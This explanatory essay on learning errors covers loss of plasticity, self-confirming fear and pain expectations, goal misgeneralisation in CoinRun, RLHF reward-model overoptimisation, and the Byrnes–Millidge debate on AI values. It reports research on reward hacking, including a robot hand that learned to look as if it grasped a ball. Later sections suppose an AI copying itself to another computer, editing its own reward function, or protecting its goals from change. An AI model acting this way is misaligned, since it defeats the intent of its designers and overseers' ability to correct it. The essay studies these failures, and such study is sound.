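In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the loss without rewards or bootstrapping. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. With well-chosen settings, the network classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear network or worse, depending on the settings.

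In a second test, a larger network learned to recognise 5 kinds of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds as new ones arrived. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a new network trained on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5 per cent less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which engineers also use to train language models. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when they kept the friction constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

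The floor did not change in that experiment, but the robot's data changed with its behaviour, and bootstrapping can also shift the targets. Bootstrapping is not necessary for loss of plasticity, because the networks in the picture experiments lost it while training on fixed correct answers. Dohare and colleagues measured the reward the robot earned, so we can't tell from the walking experiment how much of the collapse came from wrong values and how much from a policy that could no longer improve.

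Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The weight on a feature that is always 0 never changes, however large the prediction error. The remaining units had also become more alike, which can prevent discrimination learning.

The weights had also grown steadily in the walking experiment. This might reduce plasticity because an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one. These measurements alone do not show whether dormant units and large weights cause the problem or only accompany it. Better evidence comes from methods that change them and restore learning.

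One such method, L2 regularisation, moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It preserved plasticity in many of the experiments, but in the walking task the weights became so small that the robot did not stick to good behaviour. Shrink and Perturb, which combines L2 regularisation with small random changes to the weights, also helped in the picture experiments.

The most successful method was continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed. It works like a reset spread over the whole of training, and affects only the units that contribute least. The network tracks the usefulness uᵢ of each unit with a running average:

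uᵢ ← 0.99uᵢ + 0.01 × |output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Every so often, the method gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit adds nothing to the network's output until training changes them. The method protects new units from replacement for a while, because otherwise they would count as useless and be replaced immediately. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

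A little L2 regularisation was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the robot on the unchanging floor, which kept improving through all 50 million steps. An ordinary network can therefore keep learning for a very long time, and loss of plasticity is a problem with the usual training methods.

The remedies do not transfer reliably from one problem to another. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and common forms of normalisation all made loss of plasticity worse. In Hussing and colleagues' study of divergence, however, normalising the critic's features stopped the divergence and dropout reduced it. L2 regularisation worked well in many of Dohare's experiments but only partly prevented divergence in Hussing's. A method that keeps values from exploding may do nothing for dormant units, so an engineer has to identify the failure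 before choosing a remedy.

Larger networks seem to lose plasticity too. In another series of picture tasks, Dohare and colleagues varied the size of each layer from 100 to 10,000 units. The smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. These networks were far smaller than modern language models, for which a similar study would have been too expensive in 2024.

Continual backpropagation could also erase knowledge the agent still needs. A unit that responds only to a rare situation loses more than 99 per cent of its measured usefulness after 500 updates without that situation. If continual backpropagation replaces the unit, the agent may lose a correct value it learned from a few encounters and have to relearn it. The picture experiments were not designed to detect this, because each task either was new or still included all the earlier pictures.

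## Predictions that produce their own confirmation

In the seven-state tree, wrong estimates lasted because the network used them as targets for one another. People may have a similar problem, in which a prediction changes the experience that should test it. For example, someone who fears spiders sees a harmless one on the wall, and their heart races. The spider does nothing, but the encounter is still frightening, so the fear may be just as strong the next time.

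### A predictor that triggers the reaction it predicts

Byrnes describes a brain circuit that could work this way in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*. His main example is digestion. An animal needs digestive enzymes when it eats, so its brain has to anticipate meals. In his model, a predictor learns to do this, and an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem controls the enzymes:

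1. The predictor receives signals about what the animal is sensing, doing and thinking, and predicts how much enzyme the body will be making a fraction of a second later.
2. The inborn circuit normally makes the body produce that amount.
3. The amount goes back to the predictor as the correct answer.
4. The answer matches the prediction, so the error is zero and the predictor does not change.

In what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, as long as the situation stays the same, the predictor learns only when the inborn circuit overrides it. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the circuit raises enzyme production whatever the prediction was. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, the circuit stops it. In both cases, the circuit's output now differs from the prediction, and the predictor adjusts.

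Food gives the digestive circuit an independent check on its predictions, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that a fear of spiders may not have such a check. Suppose the sight of a spider makes the predictor forecast an arousal of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The forecast raises the body's arousal to 8, which the predictor then receives as the correct answer, so the error is 8 − 8 = 0. No signal in the brain indicates that the correct arousal for a garden spider was 0, so the fear may persist through thousands of encounters. Byrnes also uses this kind of circuit to explain compassion.

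The temporal-difference rule gives the same result if there is no reward, no discounting and no change in the situation, because δ = 0 + V(s) − V(s) = 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error would be −0.1V(s), and the value would slowly fall. Byrnes omits discounting for simplicity, but the loop depends on that omission.

The loop can also weaken when the situation changes. In Byrnes's model, each new prediction then becomes the training target for the one just before it. When the spider crawls out of sight and the prediction drops from 8 to 1, the earlier prediction should fall a little, and over many encounters the fear should fade. The fear might persist if the person always runs away, because the predictor could then link the calm to escaping. But rats in ordinary extinction experiments do stop freezing at a tone that has become harmless, so most learned fears can't be protected from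 correction in this way.

### Trapped priors and exposure

Byrnes links his circuit to what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called trapped priors in 2021. A prior is what someone believes before new evidence arrives. Alexander starts from the idea that perception combines sensory information with expectations. Someone with a severe phobia of dogs might spend an hour in a room with a calm Rottweiler and find the hour terrifying. They remember it as another bad experience with a dog, so the fear survives or grows.

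A person who fears dogs and weighs the evidence correctly would become less afraid after meeting a calm dog. Their terror during the meeting came from the fear they already had, so it is not new evidence about dogs, whereas the dog's calm behaviour is evidence that dogs are safe. The fear persists only if they count their own expectation again as part of the evidence. Alexander doubts that any prior is completely immune to overwhelming evidence.

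In Byrnes's model, exposure therapy could break the loop by producing an override. His example comes from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights when he was at school. A teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder in the middle of a stage and stand at the top until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that an inborn circuit shut down the alarm because it had lasted so long and nothing had happened. The predictor was still forecasting terror while the body was calm, and this mismatch corrected the predictor.

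The explanation accounts for why the fear stayed high and then vanished, whereas ordinary extinction would more naturally make it fade gradually. But the evidence is one man's memory, and Byrnes calls his account "speculation piled on top of speculation".

Graded exposure starts with something milder than a live spider, such as a photograph of one. Suppose the spider's shape adds 4 to the predicted arousal and its movement adds another 4. The photograph then produces an arousal of only 4, which the person can probably bear until it subsides. If the body becomes calm while the predictor still forecasts 4, the error is −4. After enough repetitions, the weight on the shape is close to zero, and a live spider produces an arousal of 4 instead of 8. Someone who looks away while still frightened may miss this correction and learn much less.

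### How expectations change pain

Nobody has tested Byrnes's circuit directly, but there is good experimental evidence of a similar loop in pain. In *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*, Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) first taught people to associate cues with high or low temperatures. According to *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, the cues were abstract shapes shown with drawings of thermometers. Later, a shape appeared before each burst of real heat on the arm or leg, and people rated how much pain they expected and then how much they felt.

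The heat did not depend on the shape, so by the usual learning rule people should eventually have expected the same pain after every shape. Instead, they kept feeling more pain after the shapes that stood for high temperatures, and their brain responses to the heat shifted in the same direction. The pain they felt influenced how much pain they expected next time.

Jepma and colleagues also found a bias in learning. After a shape that signalled high pain, people changed their expectations more when the heat hurt more than expected than when it hurt less. After a shape that signalled low pain, they changed their expectations more when the heat hurt less than expected.

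A simple model includes both effects. The weight ω sets how much expectation alters the pain:

felt pain = (1 − ω) × pain from the heat alone + ω × expected pain

new expectation = old expectation + α × (felt pain − expected pain)

Suppose the heat alone would hurt 50, the person expects 70, and ω is 0.2. The felt pain is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54, so the error is −16 instead of −20. The expectation still falls to 50, but a fifth more slowly. Correction would stop only if ω were 1, meaning the heat made no difference to the pain.

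Biased learning can keep the expectation wrong. Suppose the heat comes at three strengths that would cause pain of 30, 50 and 70, each equally likely after either shape. The learning rate α is 0.2 for errors in the direction the shape suggests and 0.05 for errors in the opposite direction. After a high-pain shape, the expectation settles at about 60, where larger but less frequent increases balance the decreases. The table shows the long-run averages, and its first two rows use the same learning rate for both kinds of error.

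| Expectation alters pain | Learning favours confirmation | Expected after high-pain shape | Expected after low-pain shape | Difference in felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 40 | 4 |

A lasting effect on pain requires both mechanisms, and the models Jepma and colleagues fitted to their data led to the same conclusion. The pain also has to vary. If the heat alone always caused a pain level of exactly 50, someone who expected 60 would never feel more pain than expected, so their expectation would fall to 50 despite the bias.

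In the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018), Jepma gives the example of a patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery and dismisses a painless walk as a coincidence, when it is a sign of recovery. She suggests such processes may contribute to chronic pain, although the experiments used brief heat.

### Other people's ratings as a cue

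In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 111 people with cues that needed no training. Before each burst of heat, ten dots appeared on a scale. The experimenters described the dots as earlier participants' ratings of the same heat, but had generated them at random around a high or low average. In two other tasks, people rated the pain of someone in a video and their own effort in mentally rotating objects.

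High dots led to higher ratings in all three tasks. The effect weakened modestly over three days but remained substantial after up to 72 trials. The average ω was between 0.16 and 0.22, so the ratings depended much more on the stimulus than on the expectation. In every task, people learned more from errors that agreed with the dots. People whose ratings followed the dots closely in one task tended to follow them closely in the others (correlations of 0.29 to 0.54).

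These results are weaker evidence of a self-sustaining error than those from the experiments with shapes. Each set of dots was supposed to be new information about the next stimulus, so participants who believed this had reason to expect more pain after high dots every time. Yazdanpanah and colleagues tested a model in which people follow the dots and learn nothing. It fitted worse overall, but it described some participants well in the tasks on effort and other people's pain.

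People might also report more pain without feeling more. Jepma and colleagues found evidence against this, as their cues changed the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that tracks physical pain. However, *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (2025) reports no such change when the cues carried no information about the heat, although their effect on ratings again decreased without disappearing. Expectations may therefore sometimes change how people judge pain more than how their bodies respond to heat.

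Other experiments show people revising what a cue means. In *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* (2025), the model that best explained people's pain updated the value of each cue from the painful stimulation that followed, even though people had been told that the cues were always truthful. In *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain* (2022), experimenters reversed the meaning of two cues. Expectations changed clearly in people who had received instructions and more weakly in people who had to learn from experience.

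A biased learner could behave in the same way. The bias preserves an expectation best when the evidence is mixed. Once a high-pain cue comes before mild heat nearly every time, few outcomes confirm the old expectation, and the small downward corrections add up.

### Learning more from outcomes that support a choice

Stefano Palminteri, Germain Lefebvre and colleagues found a related bias in people's choices between options with uncertain rewards. In one of their 2017 experiments, people saw what their chosen option paid and what the rejected one would have paid. They learned more from outcomes that suggested they had chosen correctly, which occurred when the chosen option did better than expected or the rejected one did worse.

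Suppose one option pays 10 on 60 per cent of trials and another pays 10 on 40 per cent, so their true values are 6 and 4. If a person's learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that support their choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it, their average estimates depend on which option they usually choose.

| Learner | Estimate for the better option | Estimate for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
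| Unbiased | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Biased, usually chooses the better option | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Biased, usually chooses the worse option | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Full feedback was the most reliable remedy for learning traps, where people avoid the evidence they need, but it may not be enough when predictions produce their own confirmation. A person who starts with the worse option sees every outcome and still prefers it, at least until a run of bad luck makes them switch.

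Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz argued in 2022 that biased learners can earn more than unbiased ones when their choices are somewhat random. The bias widens the gap between the estimates, from 2 to 6.4 in the second row of the table, so a small lapse is less likely to lead to the wrong choice. The bias helps as long as most learners find the better option early.

A more basic objection is that the bias may not be in learning at all. Someone who chooses an option, wins nothing and chooses it again may have learned little from the outcome, or may simply tend to repeat choices. Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that if people have this tendency and the model leaves it out, the fitted learning rates can look biased even when the learning itself is not.

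Palminteri tested this in 2023 by reanalysing nine experiments with 363 participants. When he added a tendency to repeat choices to the model, the estimated bias shrank considerably but remained above zero overall. Earlier estimates were therefore probably too high, but repetition does not seem to explain the whole effect.

The pain experiments avoid part of this problem because people rated their expectations instead of choosing between options. However, Yazdanpanah and colleagues found a similar carryover between trials in these ratings. More pain on one trial raised people's expectation of pain on the next, even when the cue was different. The learning bias remained after the researchers included this carryover in their model.

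### Drugs and the error signal

Addictive drugs may distort the error signal more directly. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine through its chemical action, whether or not the user expected the drug. David Redish proposed in 2004 that this dopamine acts as a positive prediction error that learning can never cancel. In the notation used so far, his rule is:

δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

D is the dopamine that the drug produces by itself, and max means the larger of the two quantities. The error can therefore never fall below D, however high V(s) becomes.

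Suppose r + γV(s′) is 10, D is 2 and the learning rate is 0.25. With an ordinary reward, D would be zero and the value would settle at 10. With the drug, the error is still 2 when the value reaches 10, so each further dose raises the value by 0.5. After another 100 doses, the value is 60 and still growing.

The growth depends on the maximum in the rule. If the drug's dopamine were added to the usual error, δ would be 10 − V(s) + 2, and learning would stop at a value of 12, overvaluing the drug by only a fixed amount. Redish's theory needs the stronger assumption that no expectation, however high, can offset the drug's dopamine.

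Blocking can test this assumption. It normally occurs because an earlier cue already predicts the reward, which leaves no error to drive learning about a new cue. Under Redish's rule, a drug produces an error of at least D, so the new cue should gain value on every trial and blocking should fail.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction with cocaine in 2007. Rats that had already learned to associate a tone with cocaine learned less about an added light than rats without that earlier training. Blocking therefore occurred, contrary to the prediction.

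In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues found blocking in rats that responded little for nicotine, but not in those that responded most. Redish's rule might therefore apply to animals that are especially prone to addiction. But a missing effect in a subgroup can easily be due to chance, and the high responders might also have differed in how well they had learned the first cue.

Blocking is also an imperfect measure of the error. If a tone already predicts the reward reliably, a rat may pay little attention to the light and so learn little about it, even if the error stays positive. The cocaine result therefore does not prove that the error had fallen to zero.

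Extra dopamine can prevent blocking in some conditions. In 2013, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when an expected sugar reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have largely ignored. This supports the part of Redish's theory in which artificial dopamine acts as a teaching signal. The cocaine experiment counts against the claim that a drug always produces such a signal, however well the animal predicts the drug. The version without the maximum fits that experiment better because the error is zero once the value has reached 12, so blocking occurs even though the drug remains overvalued.

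## Errors that appear after training, and what they are corrected towards

Engineers usually train a network for a fixed period and then freeze its weights before anyone uses it. If the network later encounters a kind of case missing from its training data, its estimate may be badly wrong, and bad outcomes will not correct it because the weights no longer change. The training results may not reveal the error, because the network may have performed perfectly on every training case.

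### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced an error of this kind with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10, which is the only reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

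This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. An agent that had failed to learn the game would have died or got stuck.

During training, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the end would have received the same 10 points at the same moment. Their prediction errors would have been identical, so learning could not favour one goal over the other. The cookie learner was in the same position when it and Joe always ate together.

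When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and increasing that share helped further. An agent that ran past the coin in one of those levels missed the reward it expected, which gave the learning rule an error to correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a repetition of the experiment, in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

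Other errors were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so they may have had little to gain from unlearning the habit.

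In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. The high value it placed on keys had been correct until the proportions changed.

It is not always clear whether an agent has made a mistake. One agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials that counted. The designer may have wanted lines, but the reward had never distinguished shape from colour.

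### What the critic had learned

The CoinRun agent had a policy and a critic. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which parts of the image most affected the estimate, the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

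They then changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest estimate just to the left of it, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The agent instead carried on through the wall all 114 times it got that far, because its policy had learned to move right.

The two could differ because this agent does not use its critic to choose actions. Like Dohare's ant-like robot, it was trained with PPO, which uses the critic only to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the policy runs without the critic, so correcting the critic would not change the agent's behaviour unless the policy then trained on the corrected estimates. The cookie learner chooses directly by its values, so correcting them can change its behaviour without this extra step.

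### How optimisation finds a reward model's overestimates

Nobody can write a reward function for "a good answer", so engineers who train language models often use a reward model instead. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

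If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Engineers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

While the language model trains, its reward is the reward model's score, so prediction errors cannot reveal that the reward model overrates, say, long answers. Training also tends to make the mistake matter more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the language model may move towards answers that were rare or absent in the data on people's preferences, so a reward model that predicts those data well may still be unreliable on those new answers.

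Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage caused by optimising too far against a learned reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

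As optimisation continued, the true score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the true score, and d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

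If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It would return to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting point because each update builds on the last.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the exact curve is less well established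 than the rise and fall.

Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher scores then raises the true score by half as much, on average, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

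Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Penalising movement away from the original answers had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Fresh judgements on the new answers

The direct remedy is to ask people about the answers that the language model now gives. If they prefer a 300-word answer to a 1,000-word one, a new reward model can learn this preference, for which the old one had no evidence. An offline agent gets the same kind of correction when it finally tries the food stall.

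Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might help. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the true score, so the total is:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, a single round ends with a true score of about 0. Two rounds would reach 2.6, three 4.1 and four 5.1. These figures depend on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances from each round being additive. Even then, new judgements do not reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise.

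Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the larger reward model compared the answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

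In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true scores of policies restarted from the original language model stayed above zero even at that distance. The reward model's scores also came closer to the judge's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the researchers never fully eliminated overoptimisation. Their results depended on what they carried over from one round to the next.

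| Carried over | Best option | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | All rounds together | Newest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds: a smaller improvement |
| Reward models | Newest model alone did about as well as any combination | Combining old and new models: little benefit with small reward models, more with larger ones |
| Policy | None: restart from the original language model | Continue from the last policy: poor scores. Start between old and new: steady improvement, but still behind |

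By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model four times as many judgements as the newest round alone. The fixed-size sample also included old judgements, but training on it worked only slightly better than training on the newest round alone. Pooling therefore probably helped mostly by providing more data.

Correcting the reward model may not correct the behaviour it has already produced. When training continued from the last policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, a new reward model has few alternatives to score more highly. Restarting the policy while keeping the judgements resembles the resets that helped value networks recover from too much early training.

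Gao's calculation assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the worst option in Wolf's experiments. But the calculation also divides one distance into short steps, whereas Wolf's policies trained long enough in a single round to overoptimise. Shorter rounds might have left them able to recover.

Two papers give further reasons for caution. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) considers a method that trains directly on preferences and compares each new model with the previous one. If noisy judgements have distorted the previous model, the distortion enters the next round's objective and may grow. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that repeated relabelling did not substantially suppress an amplified bias until the fifth round, and that answer quality improved less at that point.

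In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining the reward model on the tricks the language model had discovered did not stop the language model from exploiting the scores. The old and new reward models were 78.5 and 78.6 per cent accurate on a standard test, so that test would not have revealed whether the retraining had worked. Adding penalties for these tricks during training, and updating them as new tricks appeared, gave better answers in counselling and creative writing. This method can penalise a trick only after it has appeared in the answers.

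All these methods correct the reward model towards the judgements of whoever supplies the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Asking the same people to judge more of the same camera views would only have confirmed the error.

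### Language models without a critic

When PPO trains a language model, the critic predicts the final reward after each token (a word or part of a word). Some newer methods do without these predictions. The usual reasons are that PPO is often unstable and takes a lot of computation (*λ-GRPO*, 2025). The best-known alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are right and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers count as 0.75 better than expected and the wrong ones as 0.25 worse, before any rescaling.

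GRPO has no learned value estimate that could be wrong. In the basic version, however, every token in an answer gets the same credit, even those in a bad step of an answer that happened to be right. A critic could in principle assign different values to good and bad steps.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. On problems that need long reasoning, performance fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The paper attributes the failure to biased value estimates. A reward model learns to judge complete answers, while a critic must predict how an unfinished one will turn out, so a good reward model may make a poor critic.

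*SPPO* (2026) plots a critic's estimates for ten randomly chosen problems. The curves for right and wrong answers typically overlapped until the last few tokens. Some overlap is reasonable, because even a perfect critic could not distinguish two answers before one of them went wrong, but mistakes in long reasoning often come well before the end. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that critics' estimates can also stop matching the policy as it changes, though critics can speed up learning.

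*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO and found neither better in every setting. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of data. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping, and matched versions that relied on it lightly. This would make sense if the critic's estimates are biased but steady, since such estimates help when there are few outcomes to average but hurt when there are many.

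### Too much updating or too little

CoinRun and the reward-model experiments illustrate the two sides of a dilemma that Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If an agent's desires stop updating, any that have generalised wrongly stay wrong, but if they keep updating, they fit the reward function ever more closely, including its flaws. Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralisation to a failure to update desires, and specification gaming to updates that make them worse.

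Byrnes doubts that stopping training when the true score peaks, as it does in Gao's curves, would work in general. It requires the agent to learn the intended goal before the flaws, as it might if the intended goal were simpler. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so the second goal is more closely tied to the feedback. He expects an agent to learn that goal first, which would leave no good time to stop.

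Freezing a good desire has its own problem. Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, attach a very high value to it and prevent that value from changing. The concept would still change as the AI learned about the world, and the AI might eventually consider a new technology that fits the concept in some ways but not in others. A person would think about the case from several angles and notice how each made them feel, which Byrnes interprets as consulting an innate reward function again. An AI without human-like social instincts could not do this. It might form a preference almost at random, reject every option, or develop new concepts that start with a value of zero.

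A frozen agent's behaviour is also harder to predict. Designers can at least study a reward function to see which strategies would score well, but an agent's values when its updates stop may depend on the order of its experiences, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start its training.

Continued updating does not prevent every generalisation error, because an agent has to judge a plan before it has experienced the result. In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the examples of an AI that copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward function. The prediction error comes too late to prevent either action. He sees a human parallel in alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They change the reward to match their judgement of alcohol, whereas learning normally changes the judgement to match the reward.

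Byrnes prefers to block only some updates in some situations, which he thinks is part of how human compassion works. One commenter on *Perils* warned that there may be no safe middle point, because an agent can have both desires that fit the reward's flaws and desires that have generalised badly.

### Culture and reasoning

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that an AI might think through new cases much as people do. He pointed out that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions acquired from human writing and later training.

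Millidge also thinks that innate social drives explain less of human morality than Byrnes supposes. In his view, people learn much of their morality from their culture, extend it by deliberate reasoning, and gradually come to feel the conclusions intuitively. His main example is utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. He argues that hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the eighteenth century, but that some people now feel them strongly. He adds that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw the suffering every day. That claim is too sweeping, partly because it ignores the objections of the slaves themselves. Still, attitudes have changed much faster than innate drives could have evolved, so learning must account for much of the change.

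If Millidge is right, reasoning can correct a value without any new outcome, somewhat as replay does. A person who concludes that a stranger suffers just as a friend does could then adjust the value they place on the stranger's welfare towards the value they place on the friend's. But if nothing in the person's later experience rewarded concern for strangers, ordinary prediction errors might gradually undo this change.

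Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. For instance, they are especially likely to adopt the habits and preferences of people they admire. Reasoning can extend compassion in new directions, but it has to start from something people already find motivating, so movements don't form around arbitrary goals.

The two men disagree about whether moral ideas can take hold in a learner that has no social drives. History does not settle this, because both expect attitudes to vary between cultures that share the same innate drives. A better test would be to train an AI on human writing, give it a long period of reinforcement learning with no reward for moral behaviour, and see whether it kept the values it had learned from the writing.

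Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, and attributes this mostly to their imitation of human text. He expects reinforcement learning to increasingly influence future systems, and imitation to matter less or disappear. He also told Millidge that he might have been thinking about part of the problem in the wrong way.

### Strange proxies or accurate reward-seeking

Another dispute concerns what continued learning would produce. Byrnes expects a capable agent to become good at getting reward, and so to find and exploit the flaws in its reward function. A commenter on his work thought the agent would more likely learn some complicated proxy for reward, which would lead to alien behaviour once circumstances were different enough.

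Byrnes replied that this may be true of weak learning algorithms but not of strong ones. People 100,000 years ago had no ice cream, video games or fentanyl. If human desires were crude proxies that broke down in new conditions, people would have had no reason to end up with things that trigger their innate rewards so strongly. He also argued that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning, because the agent tries the plans it overrates and learns from the results. He made exceptions for actions the agent cannot undo and situations it deliberately avoids.

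The commenter answered that the reward may give no feedback on the cases that matter most. One person may come to value all sentient minds, including any that run on computers, while another values only biological humans. Everyday life rewards both values in the same way, so prediction errors don't favour either. The commenter also expected a sufficiently coherent agent to protect its existing goal from further change. Byrnes agreed that an AI that modifies itself is an important special case.

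The CoinRun results give each side some support. Training on a few levels with the coin in a different place corrected most of the error, as Byrnes would predict for an agent that keeps receiving informative rewards. In the original levels, the agent still had the wrong goal after 200 million steps of training, because the coin was always at the wall.

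## Why concern for others is not trained away

The cookie learner stops assigning value to Joe being about to eat, because Joe's cookies never bring it a reward. People watch others eat, win prizes and hurt themselves all their lives, yet most still care what happens to others. Either human brains fail to correct this kind of estimate, or the estimate was not an error.

### Empathy as spillover

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy begins as a generalisation error, and that a basic form of it is a by-product of the way mammals learn. Empathy is usually assumed to have evolved for its social benefits, because animals that return favours can form coalitions and keep out the selfish.

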